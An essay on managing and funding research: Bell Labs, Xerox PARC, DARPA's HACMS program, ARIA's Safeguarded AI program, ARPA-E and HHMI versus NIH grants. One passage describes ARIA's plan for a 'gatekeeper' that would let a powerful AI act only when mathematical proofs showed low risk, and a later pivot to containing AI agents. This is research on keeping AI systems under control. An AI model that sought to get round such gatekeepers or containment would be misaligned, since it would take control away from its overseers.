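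Researchers' freedom also had limits. In 1932 Karl Jansky, who was assigned to trace the static on transatlantic radiotelephone calls, found that some of it came from interstellar space. The discovery began radio astronomy, but his managers barred him from pursuing it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, juggled and rode a unicycle at Bell Labs, but Gilliam points out that most stories of this date from after he became famous. Shannon wrote that his freedom had always seemed "something of a special favor." Business Week concluded in 1954 that researchers' freedom was partly illusory, because the laboratory had picked and trained people who would do what it wanted without pressure.

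### A brief that nobody could define

In late 1969 Peter McColough, the chairman of Xerox, told a meeting of financial analysts that the company would develop "the architecture of information." IEEE Spectrum's *Xerox Parc's Engineers on How They Invented the Future* (1985) reports that neither McColough nor his speechwriter had a specific definition in mind. Jack Goldman, who ran research at Xerox, opened PARC the next year. Its researchers later gave different accounts of its purpose. Alan Kay, who wanted to build a portable computer for children, remembered an offer of ten years of blank-check funding without having to promise any products. Richard Shoup, who worked on computer graphics, thought PARC should have a discernible effect on Xerox's products within five years.

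Robert Taylor recruited PARC's computer scientists. He had run computing research at ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, where he had funded many of the leading groups. Thacker, the engineer who designed PARC's best-known computer, writes in *Personal Distributed Computing* that this put Taylor in a unique position to attract the best people. Taylor brought in about fifteen researchers in the first year. He had watched these groups for years, so he had more to judge applicants by than the few papers and an interview that employers usually rely on.

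Taylor's laboratory had no permanent groups, and managers did not assign projects. Anyone with an idea had to persuade colleagues to work on it. Staff called this "Tom Sawyering", after Mark Twain's character who gets his friends to paint a fence for him. Thacker describes it as a continuous form of peer review, in which projects that failed to interest colleagues withered. Taylor also held regular meetings in a room full of beanbag chairs, where staff presented new ideas and got "frank and sometimes brutal feedback," according to the Computer History Museum's *Xerox PARC*. He kept senior managers away from his researchers and was generous with time. History of Computer Communications relates that he let a new recruit, Robert Metcalfe, spend several months in Hawaii studying a radio network for his doctoral thesis. The data later helped Metcalfe design Ethernet, which connects computers in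 a building.

This kind of review depends on what colleagues find interesting. Shoup built one of the first computer painting systems, and PARC hired Alvy Ray Smith in 1974 to work with it. Smith noticed that some colleagues walked through the graphics room without looking at the screen. PARC did not renew his contract after six months, and by 1985 he was about to become a vice president of Pixar. Shoup and Xerox won Emmy awards for the painting system.

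### Living in the office of the future

Nobody could say exactly what the architecture of information was, so the researchers built pieces of it and used them for their own work. Thacker explains that they distrusted "toy" demonstrations and thought only daily use could show whether an idea was sound. Kay recalls that the founders vowed that any system they built would be able to serve 100 users. This gave them a test that Xerox had not supplied, because a researcher could tell whether a text editor was good enough for writing a report without first defining the office of the future.

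Taylor had proposed in 1970 that the laboratory use a network of small computers with screens instead of one large shared machine. Thacker and his colleague Butler Lampson, whom Taylor had recruited, argued that they first needed experience building hardware. Their view prevailed, and they built a shared computer. By late 1972 memory chips had improved, Kay had about $250,000 to spend, and Lampson and Thacker offered to build him a personal computer.

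The computer they called the Alto grew out of three researchers' goals. Lampson wanted a cheap machine with the power of a large one, Thacker wanted a much faster version of an existing small computer, and Kay wanted something that children could carry around. Work began in November 1972, and two prototypes were running by April 1973. The Alto had a mouse, invented earlier, and a screen that could display a full page of text. Researchers impatient for their own Altos dropped into the workshop to help assemble them. A redesign in 1975 cut the cost from about $18,000 to $12,000. Xerox built some 1,500 over the next four years, and its engineers used many of them every day.

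A weakness of this method is that the people testing the office of the future were computer scientists. Most of PARC's programmers liked a text-editing system that required a mouse in one hand and a five-key pad in the other. Larry Tesler taught it to a newly hired secretary, which apparently nobody had tried before, and the secretary had a lot of trouble with it. Tesler himself was sure the mouse was a bad idea until he had people from off the street try it and saw them abandon the cursor keys within minutes.

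### Who made the money

Xerox did profit from PARC. Gary Starkweather, an engineer whom Xerox moved to PARC from its New York laboratory, developed the laser printer, and its profits more than repaid the company's investment in PARC's first ten years. But Xerox was slow to sell it. In 1972 a Xerox executive refused to let the company bid to supply five laser printers to a government laboratory, because it might have lost $150,000 on repairs. Xerox did not launch its own laser printer until 1977.

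The computers fared worse. Until 1976 Xerox had no organization for turning PARC's prototypes into products, and the researchers assumed that somebody would develop them. In August 1976 Xerox turned down a proposal to sell a mass-produced Alto. Kay thinks this harmed the research, because people spent the following years trying to get their old inventions to market instead of starting new ones. Steve Jobs of Apple saw PARC's displays on a visit in 1979, and Apple's Lisa and Macintosh followed. From 1980 many of the best-known researchers left, some to start companies. Former PARC staff founded 3Com, which sold networking equipment, and others led the software company Adobe.

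Nobody at PARC did the job of Bell's systems engineers. Bell also had a ready customer for its inventions because AT&T owned the telephone network, while Xerox would have had to enter a new market to sell PARC's. Even so, Bell Labs produced a great deal that AT&T did not use. In 1956 AT&T settled an antitrust suit by agreeing to stay out of the computer business and to license all its existing patents royalty-free.

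*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) estimates that free licensing under this settlement increased later innovation based on Bell's patents by 17%, and that most of the increase came from young and small companies. The published version (2020), which compares Bell's patents with closely matched patents from other companies, finds that the increase lasted but occurred only outside telecommunications. A company that funds open-ended research should therefore expect some of the results to be worth more to others. That is a loss to the company, but not to a government or charitable foundation funding the same work.

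### What the telephone monopoly paid for

Bell Labs could absorb these losses because, according to Riordan, a few pennies of every dollar Americans paid for long-distance calls supported research at Bell Labs and Western Electric. The monopoly also made long-term research worthwhile, because AT&T's managers could be fairly sure they would still be running the telephone network in twenty years. Laser research begun in the 1950s took about that long to lead to national fibre-optic lines.

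In 1984 an antitrust settlement broke up the Bell System, and AT&T had to compete. In 1990 Arno Penzias, a Nobel laureate and then head of research, reorganized the laboratory around the short-term needs of the business. Robert Dynes, a physicist who left for a university, said that researchers had once needed only to do very good work and lead their field, but that their work was now judged mainly by its relevance to the company. Bell Labs' research was still widely cited at first. MIT Technology Review cites a count in which its papers in the physical sciences received nearly 19,000 citations between 1990 and 1997, well ahead of second-place IBM's 13,020. Some of those papers must have come from work begun under the old system, so the count is weak evidence about the new one.

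Other large companies also retreated from science. *The decline of science in corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018) finds that company scientists in a range of industries published less between 1980 and 2006. Over the same period, the value attributable to companies' scientific research fell, while the value attributable to their patents held steady. An earlier version, *Killing the Golden Goose?* (2015), associates the decline with globalization and with companies concentrating on fewer lines of business. It finds less support for the explanations that science had become less useful to inventors or that companies had merely stopped publishing. If nobody can predict where research will lead, a company with many lines of business is more likely to have a use for the results, which would explain why narrower companies did less science. But this is only an association, and competition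 could have led companies both to narrow their businesses and to cut back on science.

### The laboratories nobody writes about

People study Bell Labs because it invented the transistor, which makes it a poor guide to whether its methods work. Suppose 100 companies set up laboratories with loose missions and talented staff, and 5 became famous while the other 95 failed. A manager who looked only at the famous 5 could not tell how likely those methods were to succeed.

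Riordan says that many companies founded central laboratories in the 1950s and 1960s in imitation of Bell Labs, and that these later declined for similar reasons. Fairchild Semiconductor, which sold the first commercial silicon microchips, struggled to move research from its laboratory to its factory. When Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore left to found Intel, they deliberately put research and development inside the production units instead of in a separate laboratory. Intel introduced the first microprocessor in 1971.

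The successful laboratories also shared advantages that had little to do with how they managed scientists. Riordan notes that General Electric and IBM, which also did basic research, had monopolies or near-monopolies of their own. Kelly recruited during the Depression, when physicists had very few other jobs. Invention & Technology cites a historian's count of four openings for research physicists in American industry in all of 1937. After the war, physicists could join start-ups that might make them rich, which Bell Labs could not match. Kelly and Taylor also chose fields that were about to advance quickly. By 1938, for example, a German physicist had built a crude amplifier out of a crystal, nine years before the transistor.

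Money alone does not explain Bell Labs' success either. AT&T already had its near-monopoly in 1930, but its laboratory did not yet stand out from those of General Electric, Du Pont and the radio company RCA. It came to stand out over the next twenty years, perhaps because of Kelly's methods or perhaps because solid-state physics had become ready to use. The history of a single laboratory is not enough to separate the two explanations.

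Most of the evidence about daily life in both places also comes from people who worked there, often recalling it decades later, and they had reason to be proud. Pierce admired Kelly but was cautious about copying him. He warned that under weak leaders, research could easily drift from the organization's purpose, the rest of the company could ignore it, and systems engineers could lose touch with both. He may well be right, but his warning makes Kelly's design hard to test, because anyone can blame a failed copy on its leaders.

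## How do DARPA and ARIA program managers turn a vague goal into funded projects?

Robert Taylor learned to pick researchers while working at ARPA, before he recruited them for PARC. Unlike PARC, ARPA had no laboratory of its own. The agency, renamed DARPA in 1972, hires scientists and engineers as program managers for a few years. Each manager designs a research program, pays outside teams to carry it out, and can change or stop their work. The US Defense Department founded the agency in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, to prevent further technological surprises. By 2021 it had about 100 program managers and spent about $3.5 billion a year.

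DARPA's goal of preventing surprises is about as ill-defined as curing cancer. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program, or HACMS, shows how a manager turns such a goal into work that somebody can check. The program cost $80 million over four and a half years. In 2017, professional hackers attacked one of its helicopters in flight, with two test pilots on board, and failed to disrupt it.

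### Hiring for a few years

Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist at Tufts University, managed programs at DARPA from 2011 to 2014. She writes in *Serving as a DARPA PM* (2021) that every manager's badge has an expiry date and that nobody may stay longer than six years. Managers therefore work quickly and don't have time to accumulate power within the agency. Fisher risked little by taking the job, because she kept her tenure and Tufts kept paying her salary, which DARPA reimbursed.

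Joshua Elliott, a physicist who managed DARPA programs from 2017 to 2023, describes how DARPA hires program managers in Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs*. The main part of the job interview is a practice pitch for a program. He estimates that nine times out of ten, the new manager ends up running a modified version of that program or something else entirely. DARPA wanted people with ambitious ideas, drive and the ability to communicate, and gave little thought to management experience. Elliott says it took him longer than he would have liked to learn how much of the job is managing people.

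A fixed term weakens the career concerns that Holmstrom modelled, because a DARPA manager often leaves before the results arrive. Fisher left halfway through HACMS, three years before the helicopter test. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) notes that a program's success or failure need not affect its manager's next job. The remaining career incentive is the manager's reputation among researchers in the field, which can lead to senior posts.

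### The Heilmeier questions

HACMS started from the idea that formal methods, mathematical techniques for proving that software meets its specification, could protect vehicles from hackers. Most experts thought such proofs were practical only for toy problems. Many managers turn an idea like this into a program by working through a list of questions named after George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977. The table answers these questions for HACMS using accounts that Fisher and others published after the program was under way, so the answers may be tidier than those in the original pitch.

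| Heilmeier's question | Answer for HACMS |
|---|---|
| What are you trying to do, in plain language? | Build vehicle software that a remote attacker cannot take over |
| How do people do it now, and what are the limits? | Ordinary software has bugs that hackers exploit; in 2011 researchers took control of a car in four ways without touching it |
| What is new, and why might it work? | Write the software and the proof of its security together; two teams had already done this for smaller systems |
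| Who cares? | The armed forces, and later makers of cars, insulin pumps and pacemakers |
| What are the risks? | The proofs may take too long, the software may run slowly, or the proofs may rest on false assumptions |
| How much will it cost? | About $80 million |
| How long will it take? | Four and a half years |
| What are the mid-term and final exams? | Professional hackers attack the vehicles at the end of each phase |

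A manager must also explain why DARPA, rather than another funder, should pay for the program. The manager then has half an hour to present the program to the agency's leaders and another half-hour to answer their questions. The leaders either approve it or send it back for more work.

Nixon could not answer the third question well about cancer, because nobody could say how much of the necessary biology was missing. Fisher could point to two finished pieces of software. One was seL4, the core of an operating system, which had about 10,000 lines of code and a proof of about 480,000 lines that took 11 person-years. The other was CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) that had been proved correct. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) calls the existence of this software crucial to DARPA's decision.

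Managers can also test an idea before they pitch it. Fisher's slides *Influencing DARPA* (2019) describe a study group of 30 outside experts that runs eight to ten workshops a year, each with 15 to 35 participants, to alert DARPA to subjects it may have missed. A manager can also pay for a "seedling", a one- to two-year study that costs less than $1 million.

### Choosing teams that fit together

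DARPA's *High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS)* (2012), a call for proposals open from February to July, asked for technology to build systems that were "functionally correct and satisfying appropriate safety and security properties". By asking only for "appropriate" properties, DARPA left bidders to propose which ones were worth proving.

A committee of government employees gives each DARPA proposal at least three reviews against the criteria in the call, which are its technical ideas, team, cost and relevance to DARPA. Many public funders instead ask outside researchers to score proposals and then fund the highest-scoring ones. A DARPA manager looks for a set of teams that gives the program the best chance of success, so a good proposal can lose because another team is already covering the same work.

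For the HACMS work on aircraft, the Australian laboratory that had built seL4 supplied operating systems. Galois, a software company, designed programming languages that rule out common kinds of bug. Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota wrote tools for checking the design of the whole system, and Boeing supplied the helicopter. Fisher compares the program manager's job to running a laboratory with ten of the world's best research groups as graduate students.

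Erica Fuchs, an economist of technology who interviewed people at DARPA for a 2010 study, thinks managers contribute mainly by connecting people in this way. According to Fuchs (2019), the ideas mostly come from researchers. The manager hears from researchers who do not talk to each other, notices common themes, matches them to military needs, and brings the researchers together or sets them up as competitors. Azoulay and colleagues cite a study of MIT invention records that supports part of this account. It found that researchers funded by DARPA were more likely to work with new collaborators than those funded by other agencies. But managers may also have picked researchers who were already inclined to do so.

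### An exam every eighteen months

At the start of HACMS, a "red team" of professional hackers spent six weeks with the program's unmodified vehicles, their documentation and their source code, and found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. While a small quadcopter was in flight, they crashed its operator's computer and took control of the aircraft.

The researchers then had three phases of 18 months each. At the end of each phase they had to hand working vehicles back to the red team, which checked how hard the vehicles were to attack and whether they still did their job. Without the second check, a team could have delivered a quadcopter that resisted hackers by ignoring every command. The check guards against the problem in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, where an agent neglects whatever nobody measures.

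In the first phase the researchers rebuilt the quadcopter's software, and after six weeks the red team had not broken in. For a harder test in the second phase, the researchers added an ordinary, unproved camera program to the quadcopter, as a real manufacturer might, and gave the red team full control of the part of the computer where it ran. The red team destroyed the camera program during a flight, but the quadcopter kept flying normally. Boeing's helicopter passed similar security tests, and its flight tests took place 18 months ahead of schedule.

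Because the results were good, the third phase also included studies of how to use the methods in ground robots, satellites and other military systems. Geofencing, which keeps an aircraft inside a set area, still worked when researchers simulated a disloyal mechanic who had loaded malicious software.

These tests covered only part of what "high assurance" might mean, since they excluded hardware and, until the insider tests at the end, attacks that required physical access. The red team's failure shows only that one group could not get in within six weeks. Almost everything written about HACMS comes from people who ran it, and DARPA has more reason to publicize successful programs than failed ones.

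When nobody knows how to test whether a goal has been met, a program can fund the design of the tests along with the research. In 2016, DARPA asked for AI systems that could explain their decisions well enough for users to understand them and know when to trust them. It told bidders to propose their own test problems for the first phase, during which an independent evaluator would work with them to design common problems and measures for the second (Gunning, 2016, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*).

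*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes how the program divided the work. Eleven teams built systems, while another team studied the psychology of explanation and helped the Naval Research Laboratory work out how to evaluate the systems. The experiments compared people who used a system with explanations to people who used it without them. They measured users' satisfaction, how well users understood the system, how well they did their task, and whether they trusted the system when they should. Using several measures is safer than using one, since a clear but wrong explanation could satisfy users while misleading them. But someone still has to decide which measure counts most when the measures conflict.

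### Changing course

Between exams, managers visit teams, read progress reports and hold regular calls. Fisher looked for teams that needed more money or help working together, and for approaches no longer worth pursuing. Elliott's programs met in person every six months, sometimes with 200 people, and held working-group calls five times a week. He sometimes spent a whole day examining one team's work. He admits he took on too many programs for that level of attention, and some things slipped.

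DARPA's leaders watch the managers much less closely. They hear about each program once or twice a year and can cut it back or end it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the leaders keep formal authority and the managers have most of the real authority.

Elliott had spent $10 million to $12 million over four years on software that extracted cause-and-effect claims from documents. When large language models arrived, he replaced most of it with a fine-tuned model, which worked as well on the first attempt and sometimes better. He calls this a technical failure because he had not foreseen how fast the field would move. A researcher who had built the old system and depended on it for the next grant would have had less reason than Elliott did to drop it.

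### ARIA's revised thesis

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Fisher now leads, is the British government's version of DARPA. ARIA starts with what it calls opportunity spaces, broad areas where it thinks research could matter a great deal. Within one of these areas, a program director publishes a thesis explaining what they are betting on and invites criticism.

In early 2024, David Dalrymple published his thesis for a program called Safeguarded AI. He wanted to build a "gatekeeper", a system that would let a powerful AI act only when mathematical proofs showed that the risk was acceptably low. One set of teams would build the mathematical tools, another would train AI systems to use them, and a third would apply them to real problems. He hoped a successful demonstration would persuade governments to require gatekeepers for powerful AI.

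In late 2025 Dalrymple was about to choose a team for the £18 million second part. AI companies' models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have most of the abilities he wanted to pay for. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) recounts that he told colleagues he would probably fund none of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realized he could do that. The chief executive agreed, and ARIA cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed.

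The cancellation saved £18 million, but it probably also wasted the work of anyone who had nearly finished an application. Azoulay and colleagues warn that these agencies depend on researchers' willingness to share ideas with them, so a reputation for sudden cancellations could hurt them.

Dalrymple then became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the program from the start, took over as director. Ammann's revised *Safeguarded AI* thesis, from May 2026, moves the £18 million into the mathematical tools. In it, she also gives up the hope of early international agreement on gatekeepers, which had come to look less likely, and aims instead to make society more resilient. ARIA cancelled a planned call for applications in physical systems such as supply chains and turned to cybersecurity, with HACMS as its precedent.

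By November 2026 the program had a total budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, and was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. The projects' targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. The program is due to end in late 2027, so nobody can yet say whether the new plan was better.

Revising the thesis seems well justified, because the old plan would have paid for abilities that AI companies were about to provide anyway. But a program that can change its goal is hard to hold to account. If the tools succeed in cybersecurity, ARIA could call the program a success even though its original aim was to change how governments control powerful AI. Publishing both versions of the thesis helps, since anyone can compare them.

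### How narrowly to state the goal

ARIA's experience suggests that a narrow goal can go out of date, while a broad one gives the manager little to test. ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's version of DARPA, has often chosen narrow goals. In 2010 it offered money for new ways to store electricity on the grid, but only to applicants who could project a cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour. Azoulay and colleagues report that this target later became the industry's usual benchmark. The target worked because cost was clearly the obstacle and everybody could calculate it.

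The US Air Force has tried both approaches in its research grants to small companies. In conventional competitions it specified the product it wanted, and in open ones it let companies propose whatever they thought it could use. In *Opening Up Military Innovation*, Howell, Rathje and colleagues compared companies that narrowly won a grant with companies that narrowly missed one, which should be similar in other respects. Open grants made companies more innovative commercially and made the military more likely to adopt their technology. Conventional grants did neither, but they made winners more likely to win more grants from the same program.

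Open competitions attract different companies, many of them new to defence work, but Howell and colleagues find evidence that this is not the only reason openness helps. Their results apply to companies that can sell a product within a few years, and are weaker evidence about research such as HACMS, which no customer was yet asking for.

Funding a narrow goal is also expensive if scientists must leave their own subject to pursue it. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Myers studied US National Institutes of Health grants on specified topics and estimated how much extra money it took to attract biomedical scientists whose earlier work was further from the topic. Even a small change of direction required a large sum. However, the grants attracted more productive scientists, and he thinks this may more than repay the extra cost.

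DARPA avoids some of this expense by choosing people whose work is already close to the goal. The researchers who built seL4 worked on HACMS by applying their existing methods to a helicopter, so they did not have to learn a new subject.

### Where the method fits

Azoulay and colleagues identify four features shared by DARPA and ARPA-E: a flexible organization, programs that managers design themselves, freedom for managers to choose projects, and close management once the work begins. They suspect these features depend on each other. For example, a manager who takes a risk on unusual proposals also needs the power to stop projects that go badly.

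They think the method suits a technology that exists but is at an early stage of development, in an industry where private companies struggle to bring new products to market. The mission must also have quantifiable goals and progress that managers can track. They doubt that the method would suit the American BRAIN Initiative, which aims to revolutionize our understanding of the human brain, because nobody can measure that understanding.

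By this standard, a manager can't apply the method to an ill-defined research goal without first finding a better-defined piece of it, as Fisher did when she narrowed national security to building a helicopter that hackers could not hijack. The explainable AI program suggests that this limit is less strict than Azoulay and colleagues imply. Users' understanding of an AI system also looks hard to measure, but DARPA funded the program and paid people to develop measures.

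### Do managers choose well?

The best evidence on managers' choices comes from ARPA-E, which opened its internal records to Goldstein and Kearney. ARPA-E asks outside experts to score proposals, but its program directors do not have to follow the scores. Goldstein and Kearney calculated that about half of the projects the agency funded between 2009 and 2015 would not have been funded if it had taken the highest scores. According to Azoulay and colleagues' summary of the results, the directors also ended up with projects that reviewers disagreed about more. If new ideas divide experts, this would reduce the bias against novelty that several studies have found in peer review.

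Directors often changed the budgets, schedules and milestones of running projects. They extended projects and raised budgets more often than they cut them. Projects with good quarterly ratings tended to get more money, and ARPA-E was far more likely to end projects that missed major milestones. This shows that directors respond to results, at least as they rate them, but not that they chose better projects than the reviewers would have, because nobody knows what the rejected projects would have achieved.

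ARPA-E's grants also led to patents more often than similar grants from other parts of the Department of Energy, and to publications at least as often. But patents and publications are only proxies for ARPA-E's mission, which is to transform energy technology. Azoulay and his three coauthors all worked on the official review of ARPA-E that informed their paper, which gave them unusual knowledge of the agency but may have made them sympathetic to it.

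Close management may also discourage exploration, as Manso's model predicts, because a director can end a project for missing a milestone. Azoulay and colleagues respond that the director does the exploring instead, by trying several approaches and dropping the ones that fail. If so, the agency depends heavily on hiring good directors.

### Can anyone tell whether it works?

Agencies of this kind are hard to evaluate because a few enormous successes have to justify many failures. ARPA-E has about 15 program directors at a time, and each usually creates one program in a three-year term, so the agency creates about 50 programs in a decade. If 1% of programs transformed an industry, the chance of seeing no such success in ten years would be 61%. If better management doubled the rate to 2%, the chance would still be 36%. Congress could therefore not judge the agency's management well from ten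 years without such a success, and a transformation may take decades to become visible.

DARPA contributed to the internet and satellite navigation, but there are too few agencies like it to show which of its features were responsible. Adam Russell, who worked at such agencies for 11 years, says in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure* (Russell, 2023) that he was surprised by "how little was actually known" about what makes one succeed. He wants agencies to treat their opinions about what works as predictions and test them. Azoulay and colleagues suggest varying directors' terms, project lengths and review frequency, and comparing the results.

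Governments keep founding such agencies without this evidence. John Paschkewitz and Dan Patt, two former DARPA managers, oppose founding more of them in *No, We Don't Need Another ARPA*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. They argue that America's real strength is spreading inventions through the economy. In the late nineteenth century, the United States invented less than the leading European powers but grew quickly because it adopted new technology well. They would rather fund institutions like the federal aeronautics committee of the 1920s and 1930s, which tested aircraft designs and published the results as tables and blueprints for engineers. Xerox's failure to sell most of what PARC invented fits their argument, although one company's mistakes are weak evidence about a whole economy.

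Elliott's reply is mostly political. If Congress will pay for an agency with "ARPA" in its name but not for more ordinary research on education or transport, he would take the money. He also thinks the model needs a clear mission, and he attributes the collapse of the Department of Homeland Security's version to the lack of one. He thinks the model is easier to run with a customer. DARPA can offer a finished technology to the armed forces, as it did with HACMS, but ARPA-E has no such buyer. A National Academies committee concluded in 2017 that ARPA-E needed to rethink how it helped its researchers bring inventions to market.

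## Does it work better to fund people or projects?

Program managers can direct only as much research as they have time to follow. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spent more than $35 billion on research outside its own laboratories in 2025, according to Scientific American. At DARPA's ratio of about $35 million a year per manager, it would need about a thousand program managers. Like most large funders, the NIH influences research mainly when it awards grants and when it decides whether to renew them. What it can judge at those times depends on whether it is funding a project or a person.

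### Two contracts

The NIH's standard grant, the R01, pays for a project. To apply, a scientist lists specific aims, describes the experiments and usually presents early results. Other scientists review the plan. The grant usually runs for up to five years, and the money stops if the NIH does not renew it.

The aims bind scientists less than this suggests. Nintil, a blog that examines the evidence on science funding, points out that applicants have often done part of the work before they apply, and use some of the grant for what Guston called "bootstrapping". Funders also sometimes accept very loose aims. *Scientific Grant Funding* (Azoulay and Li, 2022) describes a National Science Foundation grant titled "concrete computational complexity", which Ronald Rivest and two colleagues used to develop the RSA encryption system that later made secure internet commerce possible.

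The best-known person awards come from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private non-profit that employs biologists as "investigators" while they keep their university laboratories. HHMI now appoints them for seven-year terms and pays their salaries. Candidates submit a résumé and a research summary of about 3,000 words, less than a fifth as long as a sample R01 application. The first renewal review is lenient, and reviewers mainly check that the investigator has started new projects with uncertain outcomes. The second depends more on results. More than 80% of investigators win renewal, and those who do not get two more years of money while they look for other support. These terms are close to the contract in Manso's model, which tolerates early failure and rewards later success.

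To award a project grant, a funder has to judge whether a question matters and whether the plan will answer it. Funding a person instead requires judging whether a scientist will keep finding good questions, and a résumé shows only part of that. Warren Weaver, who ran the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences program for more than 20 years, advised new staff to talk with candidates in their own laboratories and to distrust letters of recommendation, because people exaggerate in them, expecting everyone else to do the same. He preferred to ask shrewd scientists about young researchers over many years, which is roughly how Taylor knew whom to hire for PARC. The method takes a lot of time, and it favours people the funder's friends already know.

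In practice, funders mix the two. UC Davis advises its early-career faculty applying for an HHMI award to write as though the money were already unrestricted, but also to describe two or three broad directions, each about the size of one R01 grant.

### The Howard Hughes study

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, tested whether this kind of contract changes what scientists do. Through 2006, they tracked the papers of 73 biologists whom HHMI had appointed between 1993 and 1995. They compared them mainly with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won early-career prizes, and also with 92 holders of the NIH's MERIT award, which supports highly promising projects.

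MIT News reports simple comparisons from an early version of the paper. The HHMI investigators published twice as many papers in the most-cited 5% of their field as the prizewinners did, and three times as many in the top 1%. The MERIT holders matched the investigators in the top 5%, but the investigators published 50% more papers in the top 1%.

These ratios are a poor measure of the award's effect, because HHMI picks people who are already ahead. At appointment, the investigators had published 2.3 times as many top-1% papers as the prizewinners. Azoulay and his coauthors estimated each prizewinner's chance of an HHMI appointment from career age, NIH funding, important papers published independently of a mentor, and other characteristics. They gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled HHMI appointees, and compared how much each group's output changed. Suppose the investigators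 went from 2 top papers a year to 3, while the weighted prizewinners went from 1 to 1.2. The first group's output rose by a factor of 1.5 and the second's by 1.2, so the estimated effect of the award would be 1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25, or 25% more top papers.

On this basis, the award raised the number of papers by 39% and the number in the top 1% by 96%. It also raised the number of failures, defined as papers that did worse than the scientist's least-cited paper from before the appointment, by 35%. The investigators used newer keywords to describe their work, changed their keywords more, and were cited by a wider range of journals.

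Azoulay and colleagues emphasize that HHMI's scientists had more failures, which should not have happened if HHMI had simply picked the most talented people. But someone who publishes 39% more papers will probably publish more bad ones too. The estimates imply that the share of papers that failed stayed about the same (1.35 ÷ 1.39 = 0.97), while the share in the top 1% rose by about 40%. That looks good for HHMI, but it is weaker evidence of riskier research than the raw count of failures.

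### What else could explain the gap

The most serious objection is that HHMI's judges had information that isn't in the data. They interviewed candidates, and some of them presumably knew the work well. The statistical model of who received an appointment explains only 16% of the variation. Nintil compares the problem to choosing investment managers by their last five years of returns. Managers who were lucky have the same records at the time as those who were skilled, but do worse afterwards. The prizewinners did publish fewer top papers after the comparison began, which would make an HHMI appointment look effective even if it did nothing.

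The study addresses part of this. The researchers asked HHMI administrators what the judges looked for and used their answers to set the weights. Before appointment, the two groups worked on equally novel topics, and similar people often sat on the committees for the early-career prizes and for HHMI. Universities nominated the candidates and had few places to fill, so adventurous scientists could not put themselves forward. Nintil replies that universities that know HHMI's taste will nominate adventurous people. The study also acknowledges that the judges may have been good at spotting scientists who were about to branch out anyway.

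The estimated effect also depends on the method. The 96% figure comes from a technique that is more easily biased by trends that began before the appointment. The study's alternative technique gives 43%, which is still large. The evidence on novelty is weaker. By one measure, the investigators' keywords were newer by 0.027 years, about ten days.

Even if the award caused all of the gain, the study doesn't show which part of the award was responsible, because HHMI investigators got money, time, freedom and prestige at once. The money may have mattered less than it seems, since HHMI's support partly replaced other grants. The investigators had 1.35 times as much NIH funding as the prizewinners before appointment, but only 0.82 times as much by the end. Prestige may have mattered more. The investigators trained an average of 1.13 future winners of early-career prizes each, compared with 0.24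 in the comparison group, and the study suggests that adventurous students and postdoctoral researchers sought out HHMI laboratories. Some of the extra discoveries may therefore have come from attracting better students and postdocs, who would otherwise have worked in other laboratories.

NIH grants have also become longer, which narrows the contrast. The study gives three years as the typical length of an R01, because it pools grants made between 1960 and 2002. Fewer than a tenth of R01s now run for three years or less.

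Azoulay told MIT News that the paper was a first look at the topic and did not conclude that the NIH should copy HHMI. He said nobody knew the right mix of exploring new ideas and refining existing ones. Much of the benefit of a discovery comes from later improvements, which shorter and narrower grants can pay for.

### What the NIH got for its money

In 2004 the NIH founded its own award for adventurous scientists, the Director's Pioneer Award, which pays about $700,000 a year for five years. An evaluation compared 35 winners from 2004 to 2006 with scientists on similar R01s, HHMI investigators, unsuccessful finalists and random sets of R01s. It used both citations and ratings of 1,923 papers by 94 experts. The Pioneers and the HHMI investigators did about equally well, followed by the finalists and then the scientists on similar R01s.

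The results look worse per dollar. The Pioneers published fewer than 300 papers, and the same money would have funded about twice as many through ordinary R01s. Most random sets of R01s with the same total cost also received more total citations. The Pioneers' best papers were cited more than the best papers in those sets, but the evaluation does not give the cost per highly cited paper, which a funder would need to know if it cared mainly about rare breakthroughs.

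Interviews with earlier winners fit the idea that they took risks. Of the 21 who answered, 7 had changed their research plan and 6 thought their project had failed. But 80% of the unsuccessful applicants carried out at least part of their idea anyway, and 24% carried out all of it. If the winners would have done the same, the award added less than their papers suggest.

### Person awards for ordinary scientists

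HHMI and the Pioneer Award fund very few people. The Transmitter's *Howard Hughes Medical Institute to limit eligible universities for investigator program* counted 22 HHMI investigators at Stanford and 21 at Berkeley, while 20 institutions had one each. Each investigator receives about $11 million over seven years. The NIH, by contrast, has considered capping the number of grants per researcher. According to Good Science Project's *Should We Limit the Number of Grants Per Researcher?*, the NIH cites studies showing that extra money for the same person brings diminishing returns.

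A larger test is under way at the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), the part of the NIH that funds basic biology. Its Maximizing Investigators' Research Award (MIRA) covers all of a laboratory's work within the institute's mission for up to five years. In exchange, the scientist gives up most other NIGMS grants. In its current call for applications, *Maximizing Investigators' Research Award (MIRA)*, NIH says it will reject any application that lists specific aims, because aims are "antithetical to MIRA's flexibility". Reviewers consider whether the topics deserve long-term work, and whether the applicant has shown creativity and an ability to spot new opportunities. New investigators generally get $275,000 a year. Randolph (2026), in *Highlights from NIGMS Strategic Plan Outcomes Presentation*, reports that by 2025 more than 70% of scientists with R01-type funding from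 the institute held a MIRA, so the award no longer goes to a small elite.

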